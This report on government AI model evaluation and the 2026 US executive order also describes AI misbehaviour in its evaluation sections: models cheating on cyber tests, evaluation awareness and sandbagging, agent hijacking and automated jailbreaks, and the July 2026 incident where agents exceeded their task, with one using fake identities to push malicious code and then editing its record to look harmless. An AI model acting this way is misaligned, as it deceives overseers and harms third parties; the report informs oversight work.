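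An attacker chooses requests deliberately and learns from each refusal, so the chance of success can rise over successive attempts. A method that works once will often work again, and the attacker can share it with thousands of people, so failures come in clusters. A model could refuse 3,000 randomly chosen requests and still answer nearly every request made with one newly discovered method. The 0.1% bound would be correct for ordinary requests but useless for predicting what a determined attacker could do.

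Computers can now do much of the searching for attacks. In February 2026 UK AISI introduced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Evaluators can respond by measuring how much effort an attack takes. CAISI does this in tests of agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as an email. It plots the success of the best attack found so far against the number of attacks tried, and repeats the search five times. GLM-5.2 withstood more attacks than the other open-weight models but fewer than the American closed ones. Each search counts as one independent trial, so the sample is only five.

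The effort needed to bypass safeguards is a better measure for this purpose, but it also can't guarantee that they will hold. Amazon's researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards even though 1,000 hours of paid attempts had produced no universal jailbreak.

### Other limits and the evaluators' replies

A model may score below its ability because of how it was tested. Getting a model to perform at its best is called elicitation, and it can depend on small details. CAISI's mathematics scores for GLM-5.2 were 5 to 10% lower without a prompt format that Z.ai had supplied. For its capability tests, CAISI had the American models' outer safeguards switched off but left their trained refusals in place, so those models may be somewhat more capable than their scores suggest. A fair test can prove that a model can do something, but a failure proves only that it did not do it under those conditions, so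 the tests are better at detecting dangers than at ruling them out.

Evaluators reply that they can check and report their set-up. CAISI reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores before relying on its own results, and it publishes its computing budgets. UK AISI has released a tool that allocates more computing to the tasks where results are most uncertain.

Scores can also be too high when models cheat. All five OpenAI and Anthropic models in a UK AISI study tried to cheat on cyber tests, using shortcuts or prohibited actions instead of the intended solution, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. When evaluators asked them afterwards, the models described this behaviour as wrong less than half the time, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. Some shortcuts show real skill,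 since criminals would break the rules too, but others only exploit a badly built test. Evaluators have to read the record of what the model did to tell them apart, and UK AISI has published software to help.

Limited access makes every result less certain. Because of the way Moonshot hosted Kimi K3, the two institutes could run only some of their cyber tests. They estimated the model's overall cyber ability from ExploitBench alone, with a wider margin of error than for other models. They labelled the work preliminary and updated it in August. Updating preliminary results later is reasonable for a published assessment, but it helps less when a developer must decide whether to launch a model next week.

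Models may also recognise that they are being tested. In April 2026 UK AISI put an open-source agent in a sealed-off test environment. Despite countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who was operating it and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. A model with that information could behave better than usual, or it could sandbag, which means deliberately performing badly. UK AISI has compared ten methods for detecting sandbagging, and it tries to make its tests resemble real use.

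Even findings about a model's abilities can go out of date. The AI Security Institute found that a later version of Mythos Preview, under the same product name, completed a range called Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts, which no model had done before. Evaluators can repeat their tests after each significant update if the developer tells them about it and they have the staff.

Outsiders cannot check classified results. They do not know whether the questions were good, how hard the evaluators tried or how large the margin of error was. The American scheme uses a classified National Security Agency (NSA) benchmark to decide which models it covers. A lawsuit by Protect Democracy produced 132 pages of government records in September, but Marcus (2026) wrote in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that they revealed the framework only "very partly".

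Officials have a good reason to keep some questions secret, since a detailed test of weapons knowledge could help someone build a weapon. But they could still publish sample sizes, margins of error and a general description of the method. CAISI did this for its private tests of GLM-5.2 without printing the questions. There is no settled standard for such reporting yet, and NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* acknowledges that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge".

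### The July 2026 incident

Testing can itself cause harm. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes unauthorised attacks by AI agents between July 25 and 28. It covers 122 runs in which seven models were tested on two simulated networks. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 actions on the live internet that went beyond their task. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

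In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It invented identities to persuade the project's maintainer to accept the code, and when someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused to accept the code. UK AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm, but it concedes that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that avoiding it depended on the vigilance of the people involved.

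UK AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. The agents had not escaped from their test environment. UK AISI had also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, and nobody had told the agents to avoid real targets. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the task within the rules, but agents also misbehaved in runs with correct instructions. UK AISI had no system for monitoring the evaluation as it ran. General security monitoring detected unusual traffic on the morning of July 28, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert.

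Nine of the ten runs came from Mythos 5, which had 43 runs in total. This does not reliably show that it misbehaves about a fifth of the time, because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used, and most of the 19 actions came from one sustained line of activity. The institute says it cannot estimate how likely such behaviour is elsewhere, and it does not know when the agent understood that its targets were real.

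UK AISI is adding tighter network controls, live monitoring and checks that each task has a legitimate solution. It also planned an outside review by METR, an independent AI evaluator. *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (gHale, 2026) reports that in October, NIST, the NSA and the American cybersecurity agency CISA issued ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during the training and testing of AI agents. The guidance emphasizes unreleased models and those with reduced safeguards, which government evaluators often receive.

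The institute took a different approach when it tested GPT-6 Astra before release, as described in AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026). It used other language models to simulate the whole scenario, including the outside world, so Astra could not reach a real target. This removes the danger to bystanders but makes the test somewhat less realistic, because a simulated website may behave differently from a real one, and a capable model may detect the difference.

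## What does the 2026 US executive order ask of developers?

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, places no legal duty on AI developers. All of its instructions are for government agencies (White House, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). Section 3 gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary scheme through which developers could show the government their most capable models early. The agencies finished a seven-page framework on time, but the government has refused to publish it.

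Most of the order is about defending American computer networks. Agencies must speed up the protection of their own systems. The Treasury must set up a clearinghouse where AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure can coordinate finding software flaws and distributing patches. Homeland Security must help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get better security tools, including the most capable AI models where appropriate. Section 3 fits with these measures because its purpose is to give defenders a head start as much as to find out what a new model can do.

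### The classified benchmark

Under clause (a), agencies develop a classified benchmark for the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models and set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA makes this determination after consulting the national cyber director (who heads the White House's cyber office), the president's science adviser, the head of the cybersecurity agency CISA and, as appropriate, others from the Defense Department. NIST has a consulting role in section 3 as a whole but is not on this list. The order does not mention CAISI.

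In *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), the law firm Ropes & Gray highlighted the choice of the NSA, an intelligence agency, over a civilian body such as NIST. The NSA probably knows better than any civilian agency what a serious cyberattack requires. But it also breaks into foreign networks, so a developer might want firm limits on what it does with an unreleased model that can hack. The order calls for "use" requirements on the government's access but doesn't specify them.

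The benchmark measures only hacking, so a model that was exceptionally good at biology but mediocre at hacking would fall outside the order. CAISI could still test that model under its own agreements with developers. The order has no computing threshold like the one in Biden's order, which let companies work out for themselves whether the rules applied. The new threshold is classified, so developers have to ask the government whether their models are covered.

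Breaking Defense (2026) argued that although most of the scheme is voluntary, companies cannot opt out of the NSA's part in it. This holds for models the NSA can buy access to or download, since it can run its benchmark on them without the developer's agreement. But the order gives it no power to demand an unreleased model. The White House's summary, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), describes the benchmark more mildly, as one against which companies "may assess their models".

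### Up to 30 days of access

Clause (b) lists three things that developers "would be able to" do under the voluntary framework. They can ask the government whether a model under development is covered. If it is, they can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to "other trusted partners", a phrase that implies the government is itself a trusted partner. They can also work with the government to choose the other partners, who receive the model before everyone else.

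Many news reports instead describe the 30 days as the period just before public release, including an Associated Press story in Newsday and Forlini (2026), *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* follows the order's wording.

The difference can be weeks. Suppose a company plans to give a model to trusted partners on October 1 and to the public on November 15. Under the order, the government's access could begin on September 1, 75 days before the public launch. On the common misreading, it would begin on October 16, two weeks after the partners received the model.

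The order sets no interval between the partners' access and the public launch, so a company could release the model to everyone a day after its partners received it, or months after. The clause also does not cover a company that plans to release its model directly to the public, without early access for partners.

The clause sets a maximum of thirty days, so a developer that offered five would still meet it. Thirty days is probably enough for cyber testing, since a model can get through even a hard simulated network in hours. Human uplift studies take much longer, but they mostly concern biological weapons, which the order does not cover. Fixing the problems that testers find may take longer than the testing itself.

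Section 3 refers to government "access" to covered models but does not say what officials should do with it. They do not have to send the developer their findings or reach a verdict by the end of the period. The order does not prohibit a developer that dislikes the results from releasing the model anyway.

### Choosing trusted partners

Before the order, developers chose their own early users, as Anthropic did with the roughly 50 organisations that first received Mythos Preview. Under the third part of clause (b), developers "collaborate" with the government on the choice, to promote "secure innovation" and protect critical infrastructure.

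The order does not provide a way to settle disagreements between AI companies and officials over who should be a trusted partner. Officials might see a security risk in a bank that a company considers an important customer, or they might want to include a small water utility that the company has no commercial reason to serve. It is also unclear whether foreign governments can qualify as trusted partners, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*. This matters particularly to Britain, because its institute tests many of the same models. The British government did not respond to Axios' questions about this, and the European Union declined to comment.

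### The clause on licensing

Under clause (c), section 3 does not authorize a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new AI models. An agency that wanted to license models would have to find its authority elsewhere.

The clause leaves agencies free to restrict a model under other laws, and section 5 of the order preserves their existing powers. Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department used one of those powers to put export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. David Sacks's claim that the order "expressly forbids" a new licensing regime therefore goes too far. The White House's summary similarly overstates the clause by leaving out the words that limit it to section 3.

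Developers would also struggle to enforce clause (c), because under Section 5 the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court. A president can also amend an executive order without Congress. The clause is therefore better evidence of what the administration intended in June than of what a later administration might do.

The left-leaning Center for American Progress says in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the scheme is voluntary in name only. That dispute can't be settled from the text of the order, because it depends on how officials treat a company that declines to take part.

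### From 90 days to 30

The White House nearly signed a different version of the order in May. That draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a new model, according to IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity* and the law firm King & Spalding, which cites reporting by Politico. The White House invited leading AI executives to the signing (Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*), but called it off after technology leaders had assembled (Cooper, Cease and colleagues, 2026, *New AI Executive Order*).

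Trump postponed the signing because he was concerned that such a policy could dull America's technological edge, according to *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (O'Brien, 2026). A 90-day wait could use up much of a developer's lead over its cheapest competitors, because open-weight models are only months behind at hacking.

Sacks had a different worry, that voluntary reviews would one day become mandatory. This is reasonable, because once agencies have a benchmark, trained staff and a routine for receiving models, making the reviews compulsory is a much smaller step than building a system from nothing.

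Trump signed the new version less than two weeks after the postponement. Lennett describes the two texts as nearly identical, but the reduction from 90 days to 30 makes participation much less burdensome for a company with a launch date. It does little to address Sacks's objections, because the order keeps the benchmark, the designations and the early access. Sacks nevertheless defended the signed order in public. IAPP quoted Liz Huston, a White House spokeswoman, calling it a "common-sense approach of collaborating with industry".

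### The August framework

The order gave the agencies until August 1 to design the framework. On August 3 an unnamed White House official said the agencies had met the deadline, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported the same confirmation but gave no details of the framework's contents. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had commented on a draft.

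White House staff went through the framework with companies on August 4. Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies attended, according to Forlini, and *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026) adds Google. Almost everything known about the framework's contents comes from unnamed people who attended this meeting or heard about it. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* gives the fullest account. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) separately confirmed the exemption for open models with three people familiar with the policy, in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models*.

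| | Executive Order 14409 (published) | August framework (according to unnamed sources) |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Those above a classified threshold of cyber ability | Closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks |
| Open-weight models | No mention | Exempt, with no restrictions after release |
| Version to hand over | No mention | As close as possible to the public release |
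| Security | "Appropriate" requirements, including for insider risk | High-security storage and detailed logs of who uses the model |
| Government reviewers | NSA director decides on coverage | Officials from various parts of the administration |

According to Axios' sources, the framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or a national security risk. The NSA's classified threshold may partly clarify these terms for companies that officials choose to brief. If "state-of-the-art" means the best models available at the time, a model that needed review in June might not need it by December, even though it would be just as good at hacking. If the threshold were fixed instead, ordinary models would eventually pass it and the government would have far more of them to review.

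The exemption for open-weight models is harder to justify on security grounds, since a developer cannot recall a model that people have downloaded. Dahlkamp and colleagues note that open models do not yet match the best American closed ones, which makes ending the exemption less urgent. Many of the strongest open models are Chinese, and their developers would be unlikely to join a voluntary American scheme. According to Mitchell, officials told companies at the August meeting that they were considering adding open models later.

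Officials also encouraged companies to hand over models nearly ready for release. Test results should then apply to something close to the product customers will use. But a company that learns of a serious flaw in the last month before release has to either rush a fix or delay the launch.

Axios wrote that during the review "employees would be limited from accessing models", but did not specify whose employees. Limiting government staff would be an ordinary precaution, consistent with the access logs and the order's concern with insider risk, while limiting the developer's staff would be a serious burden, because engineers usually keep changing a model until it launches. The first reading fits the order better, but no named official has confirmed either.

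Two sources told Mitchell that some in the industry who had seen the framework felt they had received little guidance on how it would work. Others said this was because the document will change along with the technology. The framework is seven pages long and cannot settle much, so companies may have to learn the rules from the first few cases.

### The argument over secrecy

The order classifies the benchmark but not the framework. When Axios raised this, the White House official replied that the government does not have to "broadcast" something just because it is unclassified. According to Mitchell, defenders of the secrecy have cited national security and the fact that the document is still changing.

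There is a good case for keeping some of it secret. A developer that knew the exact threshold could tune a model to score just below it. A foreign intelligence service could learn from the benchmark which attacks American officials fear most. Thieves could use a public list of trusted partners to find organisations that hold powerful hacking models nobody else has, and some of those organisations may be less well protected than the developer.

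These reasons apply to the benchmark and the list of partners much more than to the rules of the scheme. Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, told Mitchell that officials may have good reasons to classify the benchmark but "no good reason to hide how the program works". An attacker would probably gain little from knowing how long a review lasts, which officials take part or what a company can do if it disagrees with a designation. In September, more than two dozen advocacy groups accepted a similar distinction in Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026).

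Secrecy also makes it hard to judge whether the scheme is really voluntary. Forlini reported that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision "baffling" and objected to governing such an important technology by "secret, voluntary rules". Congress is considering its own legislation without the text that officials are already using. Companies not invited to the August meeting have not seen the terms of the review, so they cannot prepare for it.

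The weakest argument for not publishing the document is that it is still changing. Governments often publish drafts and invite comments, as NIST does with its testing guidance. Letting outsiders criticise an early version might also improve the document.

### The lawsuit

The Protect Democracy Project requested the framework under freedom-of-information law on August 7 and sued on September 1. It also asked which companies were taking part and what legal authority the government was relying on, according to its own account, Allen (2026), *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*. The defendants are the White House's cyber and science offices and the departments of Commerce and the Treasury. Law360's *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review* quotes the group's accusation that the administration is running a "secret de facto regulatory regime".

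Some of the group's claims go beyond the evidence. Allen writes that the executive branch is now choosing which companies can release their products, but nothing in the order gives it that power. He also objects that the scheme has no legal authority, but a president needs much less authority to invite companies to cooperate than to compel them. The group has a stronger argument that the public cannot check how the invitation works in practice.

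On September 15 the group narrowed its request to four items: the framework, the terms for joining the Treasury's clearinghouse (GOLD EAGLE), the documents identifying trusted partners, and the legal authority for both schemes. The government answered on October 30 that it had found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and withheld every page. The website Bot Mutiny summarised the answer in *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026).

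The government had to list the records it was withholding. Two of them are the framework, dated July 31, and a draft executive order, dated May 24, that discusses legal authority. The other 28 are messages sent to AI developers between June 25 and September 17. These messages identify trusted partners cleared to use a covered model before its release. The list contains no terms for joining GOLD EAGLE.

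The government gave several legal grounds for withholding the framework, including an exemption for national security. That exemption protects only classified information, which is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August about unclassified material. Another ground protects internal deliberations and confidential advice to the president. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, who filed his own request, had told Mitchell in August that final decisions of this kind are "textbook public records". Officials had already called the framework complete, which weakens the government's case on this point. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on these grounds by November 6.

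### First use and later agreements

The 28 messages are the best evidence that officials have put the scheme into practice. The names of trusted partners came from confidential customer lists sent to the White House's cyber office. This suggests that companies propose partners and officials approve them, which gives the government more control than the word "collaborate" implies. The list does not identify the models or the developers.

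The first message predates the framework by five weeks, so officials were clearing partners before they had finished the rules. It also dates from around the time of the export controls on Anthropic's models, and some of the early clearances may have had more to do with those controls than with the order. The government also worked closely with OpenAI before the release of GPT-5.6 on July 9, and Google said on July 21 that it had given the government early access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model, according to Forlini.

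No public version or revision of the framework had appeared by early December. Meanwhile, on September 29, Trump and the heads of leading technology companies signed a separate voluntary accord, in which the companies promised to strengthen internal controls and work with independent auditors. Trump called it "almost like a constitution", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

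In December the six signatories (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) agreed to hire outside auditors and form internal safety-monitoring teams by the end of the year. They are to have minimum internal standards in place by January 31, 2027. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Each company chooses and pays its own auditor, so these audits are a weaker check than a government test, though they may cover problems other than hacking.

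A White House task force arranged those deadlines. It adopted its charter on October 15 and has 120 days, until about mid-February 2027, to answer questions about how the government should handle AI next. It has commissioned the president's science advisers to report on AI's risks, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). The report will cover biosecurity and the control of models as well as cybersecurity, a wider range of risks than Executive Order 14409 addresses.

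## When does a voluntary scheme amount to a mandate?

A voluntary scheme is a mandate in practice when no law requires firms to take part but nearly all of them would lose more by declining than by joining. The Center for American Progress, in its case against the American testing scheme, instead considers a programme effectively mandatory when officials punish companies for refusing requests and pressure others to join. Punishments are easy to observe, but firms may also comply because they fear a punishment that never comes, so a better test is to compare what a firm expects to lose by declining with what it expects to lose by joining.

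### The cost of joining and the cost of declining

A developer that takes part pays for it in staff time, a later launch and the risk that its secrets leak. Call the total cost *C*. A developer that declines may suffer a damaging government response, such as the loss of a contract. Let *D* be the damage and *p* the extra chance of it because the developer declined. The developer may also lose customers (*M*) and face more legal risk if its model later harms someone (*L*). Leaving aside any benefit from the tests themselves, it takes part when

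*C* < *pD* + *M* + *L*.

A voluntary testing scheme is a mandate in practice if nearly every firm that could build a covered model is unable to realistically refuse testing, including firms that think the tests are worthless.

The extra chance *p* matters because a company that cooperates can still face government action. Anthropic already had an agreement with CAISI when the government put export controls on two of its models in June. If officials were as likely to act against companies that cooperate as against those that refuse, the threat of action would give companies no reason to cooperate.

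*p* is also only the developer's own estimate, and officials can raise it without contacting anyone. If they penalise one company and its competitors think it was penalised for not cooperating, every competitor's estimate goes up.

The table shows three imaginary developers. All the figures are invented.

| In $ million | Firm A | Firm B | Firm C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of taking part (*C*) | 40 | 15 | 40 |
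| Extra chance × damage (*pD*) | 5% × 2,000 = 100 | 1% × 300 = 3 | 0 |
| Lost customers and legal risk (*M* + *L*) | 25 | 5 | 0 |
| Value of the tests to the firm | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Decision | Takes part | Declines | Takes part |

Firm A thinks the tests are worthless but takes part anyway, because declining has an expected cost of $125 million. Even if it thought declining added only a 1% chance of a government response, the expected cost would be $45 million, still more than the $40 million cost of joining. Firm B has less to lose and can afford to refuse. Firm C is under no pressure and takes part because the tests are worth more to it than they cost.

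Universal participation alone does not show whether a scheme is voluntary or a mandate in practice. Every developer would participate if they were all like Firm A or all like Firm C, but the scheme would be a mandate only in the first case.

Real developers have some reasons to behave like Firm C. Government testers have classified knowledge that companies lack, and in 2025 CAISI found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent that OpenAI was glad to fix. *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, a summary by the law firm Taft, notes that all five developers with CAISI agreements had submitted models before the June order. Several of them also give models to the British institute, although the British government has much less power over American companies than the US government does. This suggests that they find testing useful, or at least little trouble.

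The benefits can also be political. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* argues that companies often join voluntary schemes out of self-interest, and that the leading AI developers gain legitimacy and influence over the rules by working with the White House. A firm could therefore value the scheme highly even if it cared little about the test results.

A company that complies while objecting is better evidence of pressure than one that complies without objecting. In June 2026 OpenAI agreed to limit the initial release of GPT-5.6 to organisations the government had vetted. It did so under pressure from the administration, according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). OpenAI said it did not believe such a process "should become the long-term default", and its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the limited launch "bad news". OpenAI thus accepted a request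 that was probably more burdensome than a round of testing. But the request was about who could use the model, not about testing, and one company's decision cannot show what nearly every developer would do.

### Government contracts

A government can make testing a condition of selling to it. A company can still refuse, but it loses the business. In *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, a memo from the law firm Skadden, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues warn that developers who stay out of the scheme under Executive Order 14409 may be at a disadvantage in winning government contracts, get later access to federal cybersecurity resources, and miss out on being trusted partners for other companies' models. These are predictions. The order does not tie contracts to testing, and Levi and colleagues acknowledge that it does not provide for penalties.

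The government has already used its purchasing power against one AI developer, in a dispute over how its models could be used, not over testing. The Defense Department included Anthropic in a $200 million AI contract in July 2025. On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to accept "all lawful uses" of its models. Anthropic refused, and on March 3 Hegseth formally excluded its model Claude from the department's supply chain as a security risk. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the exclusion on September 25.

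*D* can be large for a company with a lot of defence business, and the ruling may have increased it. Anthropic had argued that the supply chain law covers only people with hostile intentions, such as foreign spies. The majority disagreed and held that the department could look at "*what* Anthropic does, not *why*", as quoted in CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, fears that officials could now use the law to coerce contractors. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented on similar grounds, warned that a contractor could count as a security risk just for being willing to enforce restrictions that the department considers unreasonable.

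The ruling would be harder to apply to a developer that refuses testing, because the law concerns manipulation of a system's design or operation, and refusing a test does not change how the product works. The department could more simply require testing in its contracts and buy from another company if a developer refused.

State purchasing can have a similar effect. In the spring of 2026, California's governor signed an order on certifying AI vendors. The order applies only to companies that sell to the state, but the law firm Ropes & Gray thinks standards like these can quickly shape what the wider market expects.

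### Negligence

People harmed by a company's carelessness can sue it for negligence. The court asks whether the company met the standard of care, meaning the care a reasonable company would have taken. Common industry practice is evidence of that standard but does not settle it. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an American appeals court held tugboat owners responsible for cargo lost in a storm because their tugs lacked working radios to receive weather reports, even though most tug owners had not yet adopted radios.

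Judge Learned Hand, who wrote that opinion, later expressed the idea as an inequality, under which a company is careless if it omits a precaution whose burden is less than the probability of harm multiplied by the size of the loss. This resembles the test for a mandate, but the loss here falls on other people. If a $40 million round of testing would reduce the chance of a $10 billion disaster by one percentage point, it would prevent $100 million of expected harm, so skipping it would be careless. These figures are invented too, and a real court would have much less information.

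Once most leading developers let the government test their models, a victim's lawyer could cite a developer's failure to do so as evidence of negligence. The law firm Ropes & Gray warns that voluntary schemes with wide participation tend to "harden into de facto standards of care". The firm gives no example of a negligence case that turned on government AI testing, so its warning is best read as a forecast. The victim would also have to show that testing would probably have prevented the harm, which would be difficult when the benchmark is classified and the testers do not have to give the developer their findings.

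Taking part also creates legal risks. If testers find a serious flaw and the developer launches anyway, a record of the finding could help a victim prove the developer was careless. Ropes & Gray similarly warns that a court might later order a company to hand over data about software flaws that it had shared with the Treasury's clearinghouse. *L* could therefore be small, or even negative for a developer that expects bad results.

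### Insurers and customers

Insurers can make it more expensive to decline testing by charging untested developers more or refusing to cover them. Fire insurers have long used this method to get building owners to install sprinklers. It works best when insurers can see whether a precaution reduces claims, but CAISI does not publish its test results, so insurers cannot easily use them to judge a model. An insurer that excluded all AI-related harm would give developers no reason to be tested. It is unclear whether insurers ask developers about government testing, and neither Skadden's memo nor Ropes & Gray's mentions insurance.

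Business customers can apply pressure sooner, because a bank or hospital can write a testing requirement into its next contract. Kevin Frazier and Alan Rozenshtein, two law professors, suggest in *AI Governance by Phone Call* (2026) that large companies may hesitate to use new models if they can't tell whether the models will expose them to serious risks, and that a government test could reassure them. They do not name a company that has required such a test.

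For now, a developer can tell customers that CAISI tested its model but usually can't point to a public report of what CAISI found. Careful customers would want to see the findings. Published British reports are more useful to them, so developers may face stronger commercial pressure to have their models tested in Britain than in the United States.

### Promises, state laws and legal protection

Consumer-protection law can make a voluntary promise binding. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive consumers, and breaking a public promise can count as deception. The FTC could investigate any of the companies that promised in 2023 to test their systems before release if that company stopped testing but still advertised the promise.

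The FTC already has this power, but a company can limit it by choosing its words carefully. A developer that says it "works with CAISI" has not committed to submitting every model, and a developer that makes no promises cannot break one. The law therefore does more to discourage companies from leaving a scheme than to make them join one.

States can also make declining less attractive by referring to federal standards in their own laws. California's law on frontier AI, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to explain publicly how they use national and international standards and how much outside evaluators helped assess their models, so a developer that refused all outside testing would have to disclose that. A Texas law passed in 2025 gives companies a defence if they substantially follow NIST's guidance on managing AI risks.

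Neither state requires a CAISI test, so these laws put only weak pressure on developers to accept one. The laws also may not last. Ropes & Gray notes that President Trump ordered federal agencies in December 2025 to challenge state AI regulation.

A legal safe harbour rewards companies for doing what the law encourages by protecting them from certain lawsuits. If the protection is valuable enough, giving it up can feel like a penalty. In June, Ropes & Gray pointed to the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which may protect companies from liability and antitrust claims when they share information about cyber threats. That protection could encourage companies to join the Treasury's clearinghouse, but it would not obviously cover a developer that gives the government an unreleased model. Executive Order 14409 adds no protection of its own.

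Apart from government purchasing, most of these pressures were still weak or speculative in 2026. The expected damage from a government response, *pD*, is therefore the most important part of the calculation.

### Informal pressure and its legal limit

Officials can also pressure a company privately, without issuing an order. Scholars call this "jawboning", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Government Coercion of Private Speech* (2024). A request from an official who controls contracts or export permits can raise *p* considerably, even if the official never mentions the contracts or permits.

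The main legal limit comes from the US First Amendment's protection of free speech. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), the Supreme Court considered a Rhode Island commission that sent book distributors lists of objectionable titles. The commission could not punish anyone, but it reminded distributors that it could recommend prosecutions, and police then visited them. The Court held that this was an informal system of censorship and that the distributors had not complied voluntarily.

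The Court applied the same principle in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (FindLaw, 2024). Maria Vullo ran New York's financial regulator. After a school shooting in Florida in 2018, she urged banks and insurers to reconsider their ties with the National Rifle Association (NRA), which campaigns for gun rights. According to the NRA, she also told executives at Lloyd's of London that she would be less interested in unrelated violations if Lloyd's stopped insuring gun groups. Lloyd's cut its ties with the NRA.

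All nine justices agreed that these allegations, if true, described a First Amendment violation. Officials may criticise a group and try to persuade others to avoid it, but they may not act in a way that people could reasonably understand as a threat of government action to punish or suppress speech. An offer of leniency can be as coercive as a threat.

Lower courts often look at four things: the official's wording and tone, the official's power over the recipient, whether the recipient felt threatened, and whether the official mentioned bad consequences. The Supreme Court called these factors useful but made none of them decisive. It emphasised the official's power, since people find it harder to ignore a request from someone who can prosecute them.

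A developer could use several of these points if an official pressured it to accept testing. The White House and the Commerce Department have great power over AI companies, and the developer's reaction would count as evidence of coercion. But the developer would also have to prove that the coercion violated someone's freedom of speech. In a separate opinion in *Vullo*, Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson stressed that coercion does not violate the First Amendment by itself, because governments coerce people whenever they enforce a law.

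It is uncertain how much of an AI model counts as speech. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, conclude that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. They also argue that restricting the release of open models would be a "prior restraint", a government limit on speech before publication, which American courts rarely accept. Asking to test a model is less like censorship if the developer can still release it afterwards. Officials could also say that they were worried about hacking, not the model's opinions.

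A developer might instead claim that officials retaliated against it for speaking out. It would have to show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government took harmful action against it and that the speech caused the action. Anthropic, which has long called for limits on military AI, made this claim after the Defense Department excluded Claude. The D.C. Circuit accepted that the company met the first two requirements, but found that the department acted because Anthropic refused a contract term. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces the court's argument that the department had tolerated Anthropic's views throughout 2024 and 2025 and took action only when the negotiations failed.

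Judge Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, had reached the opposite conclusion a month earlier when reviewing the same decision by Hegseth under a different law. She found that it was unconstitutional retaliation and called the government's argument an "empty invocation of national security", as quoted by CCIA.

The D.C. Circuit's reasoning would be a problem for a developer that refused testing, because a court could treat the refusal as a business decision rather than speech. The reasoning would matter less to a company that does no business with the government, because the judges were deciding whether the department had to keep a supplier it distrusted, not whether officials could punish a company for refusing a request.

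Court cases are also slow. Judge Lin ruled almost six months after the formal exclusion, and the D.C. Circuit took nearly seven. When Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit for relief in the meantime, the court gave more weight to the military's needs during a conflict than to the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", as quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. A developer could lose much of its lead over competitors during a case that long, so giving the government a model for a few weeks might well harm it less than suing, even if it won.

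Officials who cross the line into coercion may not have to pay damages, either. The Supreme Court sided with the NRA on the principle in *Vullo* and sent the case back, but an appeals court then gave Vullo qualified immunity, which protects officials from personal liability unless they violate a clearly established right. It did so because the link between her actions against insurers and the NRA's speech was too indirect (Mealey's, *2nd Circuit Reverses Ruling In Free Speech Suit Arising From Insurance Program*, 2025). In February 2026 the Supreme Court declined to review that decision (Foretek, *Supreme Court Won't Review NRA's Qualified Immunity Case*, 2026), leaving the NRA without damages from Vullo. A court can still order officials to stop the coercion.

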